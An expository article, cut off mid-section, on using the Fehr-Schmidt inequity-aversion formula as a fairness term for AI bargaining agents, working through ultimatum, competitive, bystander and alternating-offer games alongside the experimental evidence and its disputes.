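# Fehr-Schmidt inequity aversion as a fairness term for AI bargaining agents

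## The Fehr-Schmidt utility and the question asked of it

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes strong enough that a person will give up money to reduce them. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expressed the idea as a formula, which became the most cited model of how people weigh others' payoffs against their own. The formula subtracts two penalties from what a person receives, one for having less than others and one for having more.

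A designer can give the same formula to an AI agent that bargains over prices, tasks or computing time. It is an open question whether such an agent reaches fair splits, and whether the splits stay fair under optimisation pressure, meaning any process that searches for higher scores. That process may be the agent's own learning, a counterpart's search for weaknesses to exploit, or the training and selection that determine which kinds of agent remain in use.

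### The formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wrote the utility of party i, facing one other party j, as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The material payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ are what each party receives in money, points or reward, before any fairness term is applied. Party i maximises its subjective utility, Uᵢ. The envy weight α is the penalty for each unit by which the other party has more, and the guilt weight β is the penalty for each unit by which party i has more. The names "envy" and "guilt" are customary and imply nothing about feelings.

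With n parties the formula becomes

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over all parties j other than i. Dividing by n−1 keeps the fairness term from swelling as the group grows. Suppose three parties hold 60, 30 and 10, and the middle one has α = 1 and β = 0.25. It is 30 behind one party and 20 ahead of the other, so its utility is 30 − 30/2 − 0.25 × 20/2 = 12.5. The gap of 50 between the other two does not enter, because each party compares only itself with others.

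Fehr and Schmidt required β to be no larger than α, at least 0, and less than 1. The first restriction rests on earlier evidence that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Ruling out a negative β excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist, but argued that they would hardly change the outcomes of the games they studied. Keeping β below 1 rules out the odder case of a party that would throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which happens at β = 1. The model sets no upper limit on α. A party that is behind will give up one dollar if doing so costs the other side (1+α)/α dollars, which is only $1.25 at α = 4.

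For bargaining, the most important value of β, the weight on guilt, is one half. When the party that is ahead hands over one unit of a fixed sum, it loses one unit and the gap shrinks by two, which reduces its guilt by 2β. It therefore prefers to equalise if β is above one half, but still wants a larger share if β is below that.

Take a 70/30 split of 100 between two parties who both have α = 1 and β = 0.25:

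| | Party with 70 | Party with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoff | 70 | 30 |
| Penalty | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| Subjective utility | 60 | −10 |

An equal split would give each side 50 on both measures. The leading party's guilt is weak, so it prefers 70/30, with a utility of 60, to an equal split, with a utility of 50. At β = 0.6 its utility from 70/30 would fall to 46, and it would prefer the equal split. The trailing party's utility from 70/30 is −10, which is worse than no deal, so it will refuse if it can. Its acceptance threshold, the smallest share it takes instead of leaving both sides with nothing, is one third.

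An agent's utility can change while its material payoff stays the same. At a 70/30 split, raising α lowers the trailing party's utility without moving any money. Destroying some of the leader's money raises the trailing party's utility without making that party any richer. Whether a split is fair therefore depends on the material payoffs, not on the agents' utilities.

### Four bargaining games

Most of the evidence comes from four simple games.

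- In the ultimatum game a proposer offers a division of a fixed sum, and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing.
- In the dictator game one party divides the sum alone. The recipient has no move, so only the dictator's own preferences limit how much the dictator keeps.
- In the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, both parties state at the same moment how much they want. Each gets its demand if the two demands fit within the sum, and otherwise both get nothing.
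- In alternating offers the parties take turns proposing until one accepts. Delay is costly, and the discount factor δ is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when the parties reach it one round later.

### The puzzle behind the function

In the ultimatum game experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, roughly 60 to 80 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, only 3 percent gave less than 20 percent, and responders often rejected the low offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer next to nothing.

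In other experiments, similar people look thoroughly selfish. Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete for a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. After five or six rounds, the responder was taking the whole sum in each of four countries. In public goods experiments, everyone gains if all contribute, but each person does better by letting others pay. On average, 73 percent of participants contributed nothing in the final round, but about 80 percent contributed everything when they could pay to punish free riders.

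Simple altruism cannot explain the pattern, since an altruist would not reject an offer and wipe out the proposer's money. As Fehr and Charness (2024) point out in *Social Preferences*, spite cannot explain it either, because many dictators give money away. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 explanation was that the population mixes selfish and inequity-averse people, whose preferences stay the same from game to game while the rules determine which type prevails. A lone responder can impose equality by rejecting an offer and giving up their own share, but one proposer among nine cannot, because somebody else will win with a higher offer and inequality will follow anyway. Even a very inequity-averse proposer therefore does better to be the winner. Fehr and Schmidt concluded that competition makes fairness irrelevant exactly when none of the competitors can destroy part of the surplus to force a more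 equal result.

Artificial agents with the same weights α and β can reach an even split in two-party bargaining and a 100/0 split in a market with many competitors, so the weights alone don't determine how fair an outcome will be.

The Fehr-Schmidt model fits the dictator game poorly. Because the penalties are linear, a dictator with strong guilt gives half and one with weak guilt gives nothing. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt noted that a curved guilt penalty would fix this but make the model somewhat more complicated.

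### The dispute over the human evidence

Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, fiercely attacked the quality of Fehr and Schmidt's arguments. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the inequity-aversion literature as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards.

Much of the dispute is about parameter values. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 for 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of people, and that β is 0, 0.25 and 0.6 for 30, 30 and 40 percent. They chose these values to fit the ultimatum results, then checked them against the other games. In three later papers on contracts they used a simpler population, 60 percent selfish and 40 percent with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked complained that the two "feel free to change the parameters of their model" when new data come in. The complaint has some force because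 self-interest is the special case α = β = 0, so a model whose weights are chosen after seeing the results can never fit worse than self-interest.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to have found the one true distribution, that the 1999 check was "admittedly rather crude", and that the contract games were very tedious to solve with four types. They had also used the same simpler population in all three contract papers. In one of these papers, that population implied an average effort of 5.4 (5.2 observed) and an average bonus of 6.2 (10.4 observed). They granted that the model did less well with individuals than with averages.

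Binmore and Shaked think that people bring social norms into the laboratory, that the framing of the experiment triggers one of them, and that behaviour then drifts towards equilibrium if the norm is not already an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt's better argument was that this account fits any result unless it comes with a theory of which framing triggers which norm. Eckel and Gintis (2009) sided with them in *Blaming the Messenger*, arguing that scepticism is a reason to be slow to accept a theory, but not to stop people proposing one. In *Experimental Economics*, a rejoinder with the same title as their critique, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had challenged any fact in the critique.

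*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331, both clearly above zero. However, α exceeded β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, which is evidence against the 1999 ordering. Nunnari and Pozzi also found no correlation between the two weights. This matters for the 1999 account of punishment, in which a random group of four has a 61 percent chance of being able to sustain cooperation, because Fehr and Schmidt got that figure by assuming that the most envious people are also the most guilt-prone. The pooled estimates do not support that assumption, but they summarise whole samples, so they do not settle how the weights are related within one person.

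There is also behaviour that no utility over payoffs can capture. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment by John List in which about 70 percent of dictators gave money to the recipient, most often $2.50. When List added an option to take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, although every gift still led to the same payoffs as before. Renaming the options also changes people's choices, which is closer to what Binmore and Shaked would expect. By contrast, *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) reports a result that inequity aversion predicts. In a trust game, where one player decides whether to rely on another who may then share the proceeds, doubling the first player's initial allocation cut the rate of sharing from 44.1 to 20.3 percent.

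As a description of people, then, the function captures an average tendency and gets many individuals wrong.

### From description to specification

This matters less to a designer than to an economist. An economist has to estimate a person's α and β, and the model fails if the person has no such weights, whereas a designer chooses the agent's weights. The designer may set β at 0.6 to give the agent strong guilt, or put β above α, regardless of the estimates for humans. Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train agents on numerical rewards, have already used a version of the formula in this way.

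The Fehr-Schmidt utility is attractive as a specification for much the same reasons Fehr and Schmidt gave for it as a theory. It has two parameters, needs only the payoffs as input, and makes exact predictions that can turn out wrong. The human evidence still matters when the counterpart is a person, because that person will refuse offers according to their own preferences. Fehr and Schmidt took the equal split as the fair one because their subjects were strangers who entered as equals and drew their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, the designer has to justify treating the equal split as fair.

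Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed an alternative model in which each person compares their own payoff with the group's average. The choice of comparison hardly matters with two parties, but it does in a larger group. Fehr and Schmidt observe that a contributor who has fallen below the average because of one free rider can close the gap by punishing anybody, and therefore has no reason to single out the free rider. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, the first small step away from equality also carries no penalty, so even a fair-minded dictator keeps slightly more than half.

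In reciprocity models, beginning with Matthew Rabin's in 1993, people respond to intentions by rewarding kindness and punishing hostility. In Sally Blount's ultimatum experiment, responders held out for more when the proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had generated it. A responder with fixed Fehr-Schmidt weights would treat the two offers alike. Reciprocity models can capture this difference, but they are more complex because an agent must form beliefs about what the other side meant. Rabin's model covers only two players who move simultaneously.

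### What stable and fair would mean

A fairness term must be judged by how often deals fail as well as by how equal the material split is. Equality alone is a poor test because the split is perfectly equal when a deal collapses and both sides get nothing. An agent that rejects every offer below half will never sign an unfair deal, but it may sign very few deals at all.

A test of stability must also check whether a counterpart can gain by manipulation, such as misreporting its payoffs or making threats. It must also check whether the weights survive selection for earnings, which keeps or copies the agents with the highest material payoff, whatever their subjective utility.

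Pressure can act in three places. The agent optimises the formula, and may find ways to shrink a penalty without making the outcome fairer. A counterpart optimises against the agent, testing how much its weights will make it concede. And training or selection for earnings can change the weights. Which weights earn more depends on whether the proposer knows them in advance. Faced with the 70/30 offer, a responder with α = 1 refuses and earns nothing, while a responder with α = 0 accepts and earns 30, so a process that copies high earners copies the second. But if a self-interested proposer knows each responder's weights in advance, it offers the first just over a third of the sum and the second almost nothing, so the envious responder earns more.

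## Single take-it-or-leave-it offers

In the ultimatum game each side makes only one decision, so a few lines of algebra give the outcome for any pair of Fehr-Schmidt agents. The responder's envy weight sets the smallest offer it will accept, and the proposer's guilt weight determines whether it offers more than that.

### The responder's threshold

Let the sum be 1 and let the proposer offer s, keeping 1 − s. When s is below one half, a responder who accepts is behind by 1 − 2s and gets the utility

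s − α(1 − 2s)

Refusing leaves both sides with nothing, which is an equal outcome with a utility of zero. The responder accepts if the expression above is at least zero. Solving for s gives the acceptance threshold that Fehr and Schmidt derived:

s′ = α / (1 + 2α)

Guilt never causes the responder to reject an offer. An offer above one half would put the responder ahead, where the guilt parameter β applies, but with β below 1 the money always outweighs the guilt.

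| Envy weight α | Acceptance threshold | Most the proposer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% |

Each further increase in α raises the responder's acceptance threshold by less. Going from 0 to 1 raises it by 33 percentage points, and going from 1 to 4 adds only 11. The threshold always stays below one half, by 1/(2 + 4α), and reaching 49 percent requires α = 24.5. The increases shrink because α multiplies the gap between the two payoffs. An offer just under one half leaves almost no gap, and the responder would have to give up nearly half the sum to remove it.

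Envy alone does not secure an equal split from a self-interested proposer that knows α. The proposer offers exactly the acceptance threshold s′, which leaves the responder indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then accepts. At α = 4 the responder receives 44 percent of the money, but its subjective utility is zero, the same as with no deal. The threshold is also a share of the sum the responder believes is being divided, so a proposer can win acceptance with a smaller offer by understating that sum. A responder that refused some low offers at random could induce the proposer to offer more, but it would no longer be simply maximising the Fehr-Schmidt utility.

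Human responders do not all follow this rule. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) reports bargaining games in 15 societies, from American students to Tanzanian foragers, for stakes of about a day's wage. Before learning the real offer, responders had to say whether they would accept or refuse each possible offer, in steps of 10 percent. In several societies the refusals were U-shaped, with people turning down very generous offers as well as very low ones. A β below 1 cannot explain refusals of very generous offers, so an AI proposer facing people cannot assume that a more generous offer is always safer.

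### The proposer's offer

If the responder accepts an offer of s, up to one half, the proposer's utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s

The proposer's utility is linear in the offer s, up to an offer of one half. With weak guilt (β below one half), utility falls as the offer rises, so the proposer offers s′, the least the responder will accept. With strong guilt (β above one half), utility rises with the offer, so the proposer offers one half. It never offers more, because a larger offer would cost it money and leave it with less than the responder.

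The proposer's utility is linear in its offer up to an equal split, so no intermediate offer is ever best, and behaviour jumps at β = 0.5. If the responder has α = 0, it accepts any offer. A proposer with β = 0.49 then gets a utility of 0.51 from keeping everything and 0.50 from an equal split, so it keeps everything. At β = 0.51, keeping everything gives only 0.49, so the proposer offers half.

Small errors in β are easy to make, and near 0.5 they can change the offer. An agent with β at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between all offers from the threshold up to one half, so rounding or training noise will determine which one it makes. Copying human averages would not produce equal offers, since the mean β in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.331, well below 0.5. A designer who wants equal offers needs to set β comfortably above 0.5. At β = 0.6, the weight can be wrong by almost 0.1 without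 changing the offer.

The jump in the proposer's offer is smaller when the responder is more envious (higher α). It goes from 33 to 50 percent at α = 1, but only from 44 to 50 percent at α = 4.

A curved penalty removes the jump. Suppose the proposer's guilt is c times the square of the gap. If c is above one quarter, the proposer prefers to offer 1/2 − 1/(8c), or the responder's threshold if that is higher. Ignoring that threshold, the preferred offer is 37.5 percent at c = 1 and 38.6 percent at c = 1.1, so a ten percent error in c moves the split by about one percentage point. The drawback is that the preferred offer approaches one half as c grows but never reaches it.

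Many people behave more like the curved version. The linear formula predicts that dictators give either nothing or half. In the dictator game study that came closest to this prediction, by James Andreoni and John Miller, about 40 percent gave nothing, about 40 percent gave half, and 20 percent gave an amount in between. In Barr and colleagues' data, the average gift ranged from 26 percent of the stake among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia to 47 percent among the Sanquianga of Colombia and in rural Missouri. A mixture of people who give half and people who give nothing could produce any of those averages, but not the pronounced peak at 30 percent in gifts among the Gusii of Kenya.

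### When the proposer does not know α

A proposer that does not know the responder's envy weight α has to weigh the gain from a lower offer against the risk of refusal. A responder accepts an offer s below one half if α is at most s/(1 − 2s). If F(x) is the share of responders with α at most x, the offer therefore succeeds with probability F(s/(1 − 2s)).

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population, for example, has thresholds of 0, 25 and 33 percent of the sum for three groups that each make up 30 percent of the population, and 44 percent for the remaining 10 percent. A weak-guilt proposer need only consider offers at these four thresholds, since an offer between two of them gives away more than the lower one without persuading anyone else to accept. The table gives the expected utility of each offer, and of an equal split, when the sum is 100.

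| Offer | Responders who refuse | Proposer with β = 0 | Proposer with β = 0.25 | Proposer with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30.0 | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 40% | 45.0 | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| 33.3 | 10% | **60.0** | 52.5 | 42.0 |
| 44.4 | 0% | 55.6 | **52.8** | 48.9 |
| 50 | 0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | **50.0** |

A selfish proposer does best by offering one third, which one responder in ten refuses. Proposers switch to offering 44.4 of the 100 points at β = 0.235, and at β = 0.25 they prefer that offer by 0.3 points. If 30 percent of proposers are selfish, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, only 3 percent of bargains fail.

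Uncertainty about α leads even a selfish proposer to make a fairly generous offer, and a small minority of demanding responders can raise that offer further. If more than one responder in six had a threshold of 44.4 percent, and the rest had thresholds of one third or below, a selfish proposer would offer everyone 44.4 percent. Uncertainty also makes the jump at β = 0.5 smaller, because the offer now rises to 50 percent from 44.4 percent instead of from the individual responder's threshold.

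Hiding α also redistributes the sum among responders. If selfish proposers could see α, the average responder in this population would get 22 percent of the sum. When α is hidden, the average is 30 percent, even after counting the failed deals. Most of the gain goes to responders with α = 0, who receive a third instead of nothing. Responders with α = 4 lose because they refuse an offer of one third, whereas a proposer who could see α would have offered them 44 percent.

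These figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about people, since Fehr and Schmidt fitted the population distribution to ultimatum results. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play four games, including the ultimatum and dictator games, and found that inequity aversion predicted aggregate behavior better than individual behavior. An agent could reasonably use such a distribution to choose an opening offer to a stranger, but it should put less trust in an estimate of one person's α from a different game.

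Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, found a group whose behavior seems hard for the theory to explain. About a fifth of their online participants offered an equal split in the ultimatum game but gave nothing in a version of the dictator game where they started with 30 cents and the recipient with 10. Keeping the 30 cents implies weak guilt, and a proposer with weak guilt should offer less than half. However, the ultimatum stake was 40 cents, so an offer of 44 percent would have been about 18 cents, two cents below the equal split. Fear of refusal and a little rounding explain the equal offers well enough.

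### Rival proposers

Now suppose that several proposers, rather than one, bid at once. The responder can accept or refuse only the highest bid, and the losing proposers get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt proved that, for every combination of α and β their model allows, the only equilibrium outcome is that at least two proposers offer the whole sum and the responder accepts it. This holds with as few as two proposers, whether or not they know one another's α and β.

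To see why, consider a proposer who has lost. It holds nothing, the winner holds 1 − s and the responder holds s, so the amounts by which it trails the two of them always add up to 1. With n players in all, its utility is −α/(n−1) regardless of the winning bid. For any bid of at least one half, the difference in utility between winning with that bid and losing is

(1 − s) · [1 + (2α − (n−2)β) / (n−1)]

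The gain from outbidding rivals is positive for every bid below the whole sum. Perhaps surprisingly, it rises with α, because a more envious proposer benefits more from no longer having the lowest payoff. Guilt towards the losing proposers reduces the gain but cannot make it negative, because β is less than 1.

For example, suppose nine proposers with α = 1 and β = 0.6 face one responder, and the highest bid is 90 percent of the sum. A losing proposer has a utility of −0.11 and the winner has −0.04. Both would be better off if nobody got anything, but no single proposer can bring that about. If all nine bid the same amount, any one of them can raise its chance of winning from one in nine to certainty by bidding slightly more, so the bids rise until the responder is offered the whole sum.

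The experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues, in which the responder got everything in all four countries, fits this account. Responders in the ultimatum game refused offers significantly more often in Slovenia and the United States than in Japan and Israel, which suggests that preferences differed between the countries, but the market outcome was the same. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a harder test with only two proposers, both chosen because they had shown strong inequity aversion in other games.

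They also described a change of rules that would restore the effect of fairness. The responder could accept any bid, not just the highest, and the chosen proposer could then withdraw and destroy the whole sum. With ten players, a chosen proposer with α = 4 and β = 0.6 would withdraw any bid above about 67 percent, because going through with it would give negative utility. It would never withdraw an equal split. The responder may therefore prefer a bid of one half to a higher one that might be withdrawn. Neither selfish proposers nor altruists who simply like others to have more would ever withdraw.

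### Rival responders

Competition can also favour the proposer. In this version, one proposer makes an offer and several responders decide simultaneously whether to accept it. A random draw picks one of those who accept, and the other responders get nothing.

If at least one other responder will accept, a responder cannot prevent the unequal result by refusing, so it does better to accept and have a chance of the money. Fehr and Schmidt showed that if the proposer's β is below (n−1)/n, there is an equilibrium in which all the responders accept any offer and the proposer offers nothing. This condition shifts the boundary between weak and strong guilt because the n-party formula averages the gaps over n−1 comparisons. When the proposer gives one unit to one responder, the gap with that responder shrinks by two and the gap with each of the others shrinks by one, so the average gap falls by n/(n−1).

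The boundary for β is one half with a single responder, as before, two thirds with two responders, and 0.9 with nine. An agent with β = 0.6 therefore splits equally with a lone responder but offers nothing when two responders compete. A designer who sets β for two-party deals and then uses the agent in a market may get an agent that behaves like a selfish proposer.

Better outcomes for the responders can also be equilibria, but only if all of them would refuse a lower offer. The highest offer they can hold out for is the smallest value, across the responders, of

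α / [(1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β]

With one responder, the highest equilibrium offer is α/(1 + 2α). If all responders have α = 1 and β = 0.6, it falls from 33 percent with one responder to 29 percent with two, 22 percent with five and 15 percent with ten. It approaches zero as more responders are added, whatever the weights. The least envious responder sets the limit, so if even one has α = 0, the only equilibrium offer is zero.

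In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt had only one small study of this game, by Werner Güth and colleagues, in which five responders competed for a share of 50 French francs. By the fifth and final round, 71 percent of responders would accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 percent and was still dropping. In the calibrated population, the chance that at least one of five responders has α = 0 is 83 percent, which roughly agrees with these results.

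*Ultimatum Game Experiments*, a discussion paper from the Helsinki research centre HECER, isolates the power to refuse more directly. One proposer faced two responders under different rules that all had the same equilibrium for purely selfish players. When both responders had to refuse before the proposer lost anything, they accepted lower offers than when one refusal was enough. When both had to accept for the deal to go through, proposals came close to an equal division. Responders almost always accepted when accepting guaranteed their share, whatever the other responder did.

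An agent can also keep some influence after the deal is done. In the gift-exchange experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, workers compete for a job, and the one hired then chooses how hard to work. If the wage is so low that the firm stays ahead at any level of effort, the worker does the minimum. If the wage puts the worker ahead, a worker with enough guilt works harder to narrow the gap. Firms therefore gain little from driving wages down, and in the experiments wages stayed well above the competitive level. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that wins a contract on price can act on its fairness term only if it can still vary the quality of its work.

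### Bystanders

Many deals affect people who have no say in them. The ultimatum game can represent such people with a bystander, who receives whatever the proposer assigns and cannot refuse. The responder's utility then includes a comparison with the bystander, but this helps the bystander very little. If the responder is behind the proposer and ahead of the bystander, moving one unit from the proposer to the responder raises the responder's utility by 1 + α − β/2. Moving the unit to the bystander instead raises it by (α + β)/2, which is always less. A proposer with β below two thirds gives up money only to win acceptance, so it pays the responder and leaves the bystander with nothing. The responder also accepts a smaller share than it would without a bystander. At α = 1 and β = 0.6, its threshold drops from 33 to 29 percent. With two other parties in the game, the formula halves the weight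 on the responder's gap to the proposer, and this outweighs the added penalty for being ahead of the bystander.

Güth and van Damme (1993), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, ran this three-person game with human players. According to Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, the proposers and responders mostly agreed on an even three-way split in the early rounds. Later, the proposers learned to use their position, and the responders cared mainly about their own share.

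Schwaninger's own experiment removed the proposer's advantage. It involved 144 students in Vienna, in six sessions of 24. In each session, 16 students bargained in pairs over 72 points, and the other eight were bystanders whose payoffs depended on what a pair agreed. The two bargainers could exchange as many numerical offers as they liked for two minutes but could not talk. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing. Roles stayed fixed for 20 rounds, and in the last 15 each bargainer met every other bargainer in the session once.

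Bystanders received 15.8 percent of the points on average, less than half an equal share. From the sixth round on, 35.1 percent of agreements gave them nothing and 24.4 percent gave them exactly a third, but they almost never got more than that. The bargainers treated each other equally in 90.5 percent of agreements. Only 17 of 720 negotiations broke down.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula accounts for this pattern fairly well. If one bargainer gives a unit to the bystander and the other gives nothing, the giver loses the unit, gains β from narrowing the gap with the bystander, and loses α/2 from falling behind the other bargainer. The total, −1 + β − α/2, is negative for all permitted values of α and β. If both bargainers give equally, neither falls behind the other, and each gains from giving if its own β is above two thirds. Participants likewise rarely offered to give up more than the other bargainer,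 doing so in only 31 of the 890 counteroffers that raised the bystander's share.

Schwaninger fitted one guilt weight per bargainer and assumed that each pair chooses the division that maximises the product of their utilities, as in Nash's bargaining solution. This model explained 90.3 percent of the variation in what bystanders received, while a version using Bolton and Ockenfels's comparison with the group average explained 84.6 percent. The fitted weights were also somewhat related to behaviour in a separate three-person dictator game, averaging 0.38 for people who gave nothing and 0.68 for those who shared equally.

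Under the same rule, the bystander gets a third only if the bargainers' guilt weights (β) add up to at least 4/3. A bargainer with β = 0.9 can get a partner with β = 0.45 to agree to a three-way split, but one with β = 0.7 cannot get the bystander anything from that partner. Two agents with β = 0.6 would each offer half in an ultimatum game, but here they agree to leave the bystander with nothing. If one bargainer is purely selfish, the bystander gets nothing for any β below 1 on the other side.

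## Alternating offers and private information

In the ultimatum game, a refusal ends the bargaining. Most negotiations allow a counteroffer, so a responder's decision depends on what it expects to get by refusing and making the next proposal.

### The selfish solution

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved the alternating-offers game in which two parties divide a sum of 1 with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by the discount factor δ, and parties that never agree get nothing.

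Let two selfish, equally patient parties play this game, and let x be the share that the proposer can keep. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth δx to it. The proposer offers exactly that much and no more. Setting 1 − x = δx gives

x = 1 / (1 + δ)

The first proposer gets 66.7 percent of the sum at δ = 0.5 and 52.6 percent at δ = 0.9. The responder accepts at once, so delay matters only as a threat. Two selfish parties who lose little by waiting already split the sum almost equally, which leaves little inequality for a fairness term to correct.

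### Two parties with the same weights

Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, solved the game for two parties with the same α, β and δ. With weak guilt, the method is the same as for selfish parties, but with subjective utilities in place of shares. A responder that accepts less than half gets a utility of 1 + α − (1 + 2α)x. If it refuses, it will keep x in the next round and feel guilty about its lead, which is worth δ[β + (1 − 2β)x] today. The two are equal when

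x = (1 + α − βδ) / (1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β))

At δ = 0 a counteroffer is worthless, so the formula gives the same split as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. With strong guilt, both parties like the equal split best, so the proposer offers it and the responder accepts.

| α | β | First proposer's share at δ = 0.5 | First proposer's share at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 52.6% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 72.7% | 54.2% |
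| 1 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| any | above 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

When β is exactly 0.5, the proposer is indifferent, as in the ultimatum game, so there are several equilibria. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the proposer may take anything from 50 to 58.3 percent.

A fairness term can also make the split less fair. In the table, two parties with β = 0.4 and no envy divide the sum 73/27, whereas selfish parties divide it 67/33. Guilt has this effect because it lowers the value of the responder's own next offer. At the selfish split, a responder that refuses can expect to keep 66.7 percent in the next round, but guilt reduces the utility of that share to 0.53, or 0.27 after discounting. Accepting 33.3 percent now gives a utility of 0.33, so the proposer can lower its offer to 27.3 percent.

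Kohler and Schlag showed that the split is less equal than the one selfish agents would reach only if α is below βδ. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 restrictions exclude this case, since they require α to be at least β, and δ is below 1, but a designer doesn't have to follow them. Two agents with a small penalty for being ahead and none for being behind produce the worst splits in the table, even though such agents may sound the most considerate. A designer also can't assume that weights copied from people will be safe, because α exceeded β in fewer than half of the pairs of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected.

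Even when α is large enough, raising the guilt parameter β does not steadily make the split more equal. At α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the first proposer gets 57.1 percent when β is zero, 58.3 percent when β is just below one half, and 50 percent once β exceeds one half. A designer who raised β in small steps would therefore see the split become slightly less equal until β passed one half.

Subjective utility is again a poor guide to the monetary result. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the responder gets 42.3 percent of the money at δ = 0.5, nine points more than a selfish responder would get from a selfish proposer. But its utility is lower, 0.27 compared with 0.33, because its utility function penalizes the remaining gap between the two shares.

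### When the parties have different weights

An AI agent will often bargain with a counterpart whose weights differ from its own. If party 1 proposes first, and both parties have weak guilt and the same δ, Kohler and Schlag's more general solution gives party 1 the share

x = [(1 + α₂)(1 + 2α₁) − δ(1 + α₁ − β₂) + δ²β₁(1 − 2β₂)] / [(1 + 2α₁)(1 + 2α₂) − δ²(1 − 2β₁)(1 − 2β₂)]

A party's share rises with its own envy and its counterpart's guilt, and falls with its own guilt and its counterpart's envy. The next table gives an agent's share against a selfish counterpart at δ = 0.5. The last row needs a separate calculation because the formula does not cover strong guilt.

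| Agent's weights | Agent's share if it proposes first | Agent's share if the counterpart proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 72.7% | 45.5% |
| α = 0, β = 0.4 | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| α = 1, β = 0.25 | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 50.0% | 41.7% |

Envy helps the agent even when it proposes first and ends up ahead. The counterpart knows that if it refuses, it will have to make a counteroffer generous enough to satisfy an envious agent, so refusing is worth less to it. They reach a 73/27 split in the agent's favor, which is less equal than two selfish parties would reach. Envy on one side therefore mainly strengthens that side's bargaining position, and an owner who can show the counterpart its agent's weights has a reason to add envy.

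When only one agent has strong guilt, the split is equal only if that agent proposes first. If its selfish counterpart proposes first, the counterpart offers the smallest share the guilty agent will accept. That share is 41.7 percent when the guilty agent's envy is α = 1. With the same guilt but no envy, it is 25 percent, which is less than a selfish agent would get.

Kohler and Schlag proved their formula only for parties with similar enough weights and patience. The formula assumes that the proposer gets at least half, which is true in every table row that uses it. This assumption can fail if one party is much more patient, since that party may get more than half even when the other proposes.

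Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2013), in *Relative Concerns and Delays in Bargaining with Private Information*, analyze bargaining between parties with unequal patience. Each party has a discount rate, the speed at which a deal loses value to it over time. When offers follow one another very quickly, selfish parties divide the sum in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so a party whose rate is one third of its counterpart's gets 75 percent.

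When both parties have Fehr-Schmidt utilities with weak guilt, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's thresholds imply an exactly equal split unless one party's discount rate is more than (1 + 2α)/(1 − 2β) times the other's. At α = 1 and β = 0.25, that factor is 6. A party ten times as impatient as the other still gets 43.9 percent, compared with 9.1 percent if both were selfish. The fairness term helps far more here than between equally patient parties, because unequal patience would otherwise make the deal very lopsided.

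### Three parties and a majority vote

Envy protects the weaker party in these games because no deal can go through without its consent. Montero (2006), in *Inequity Aversion May Increase Inequity*, studied bargaining without that veto. A randomly chosen party proposes a division, which passes if a majority votes for it. If it fails, a new proposer is chosen at random. With three parties, the proposer needs only one other vote and gives the third party nothing.

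Montero assumed that all parties have the same weights and looked for equilibria in which they ignore the history of earlier offers. If delay costs nothing, the partner in a three-party game gets

y = (α + 2 − 2β) / (4α + 6 − 5β)

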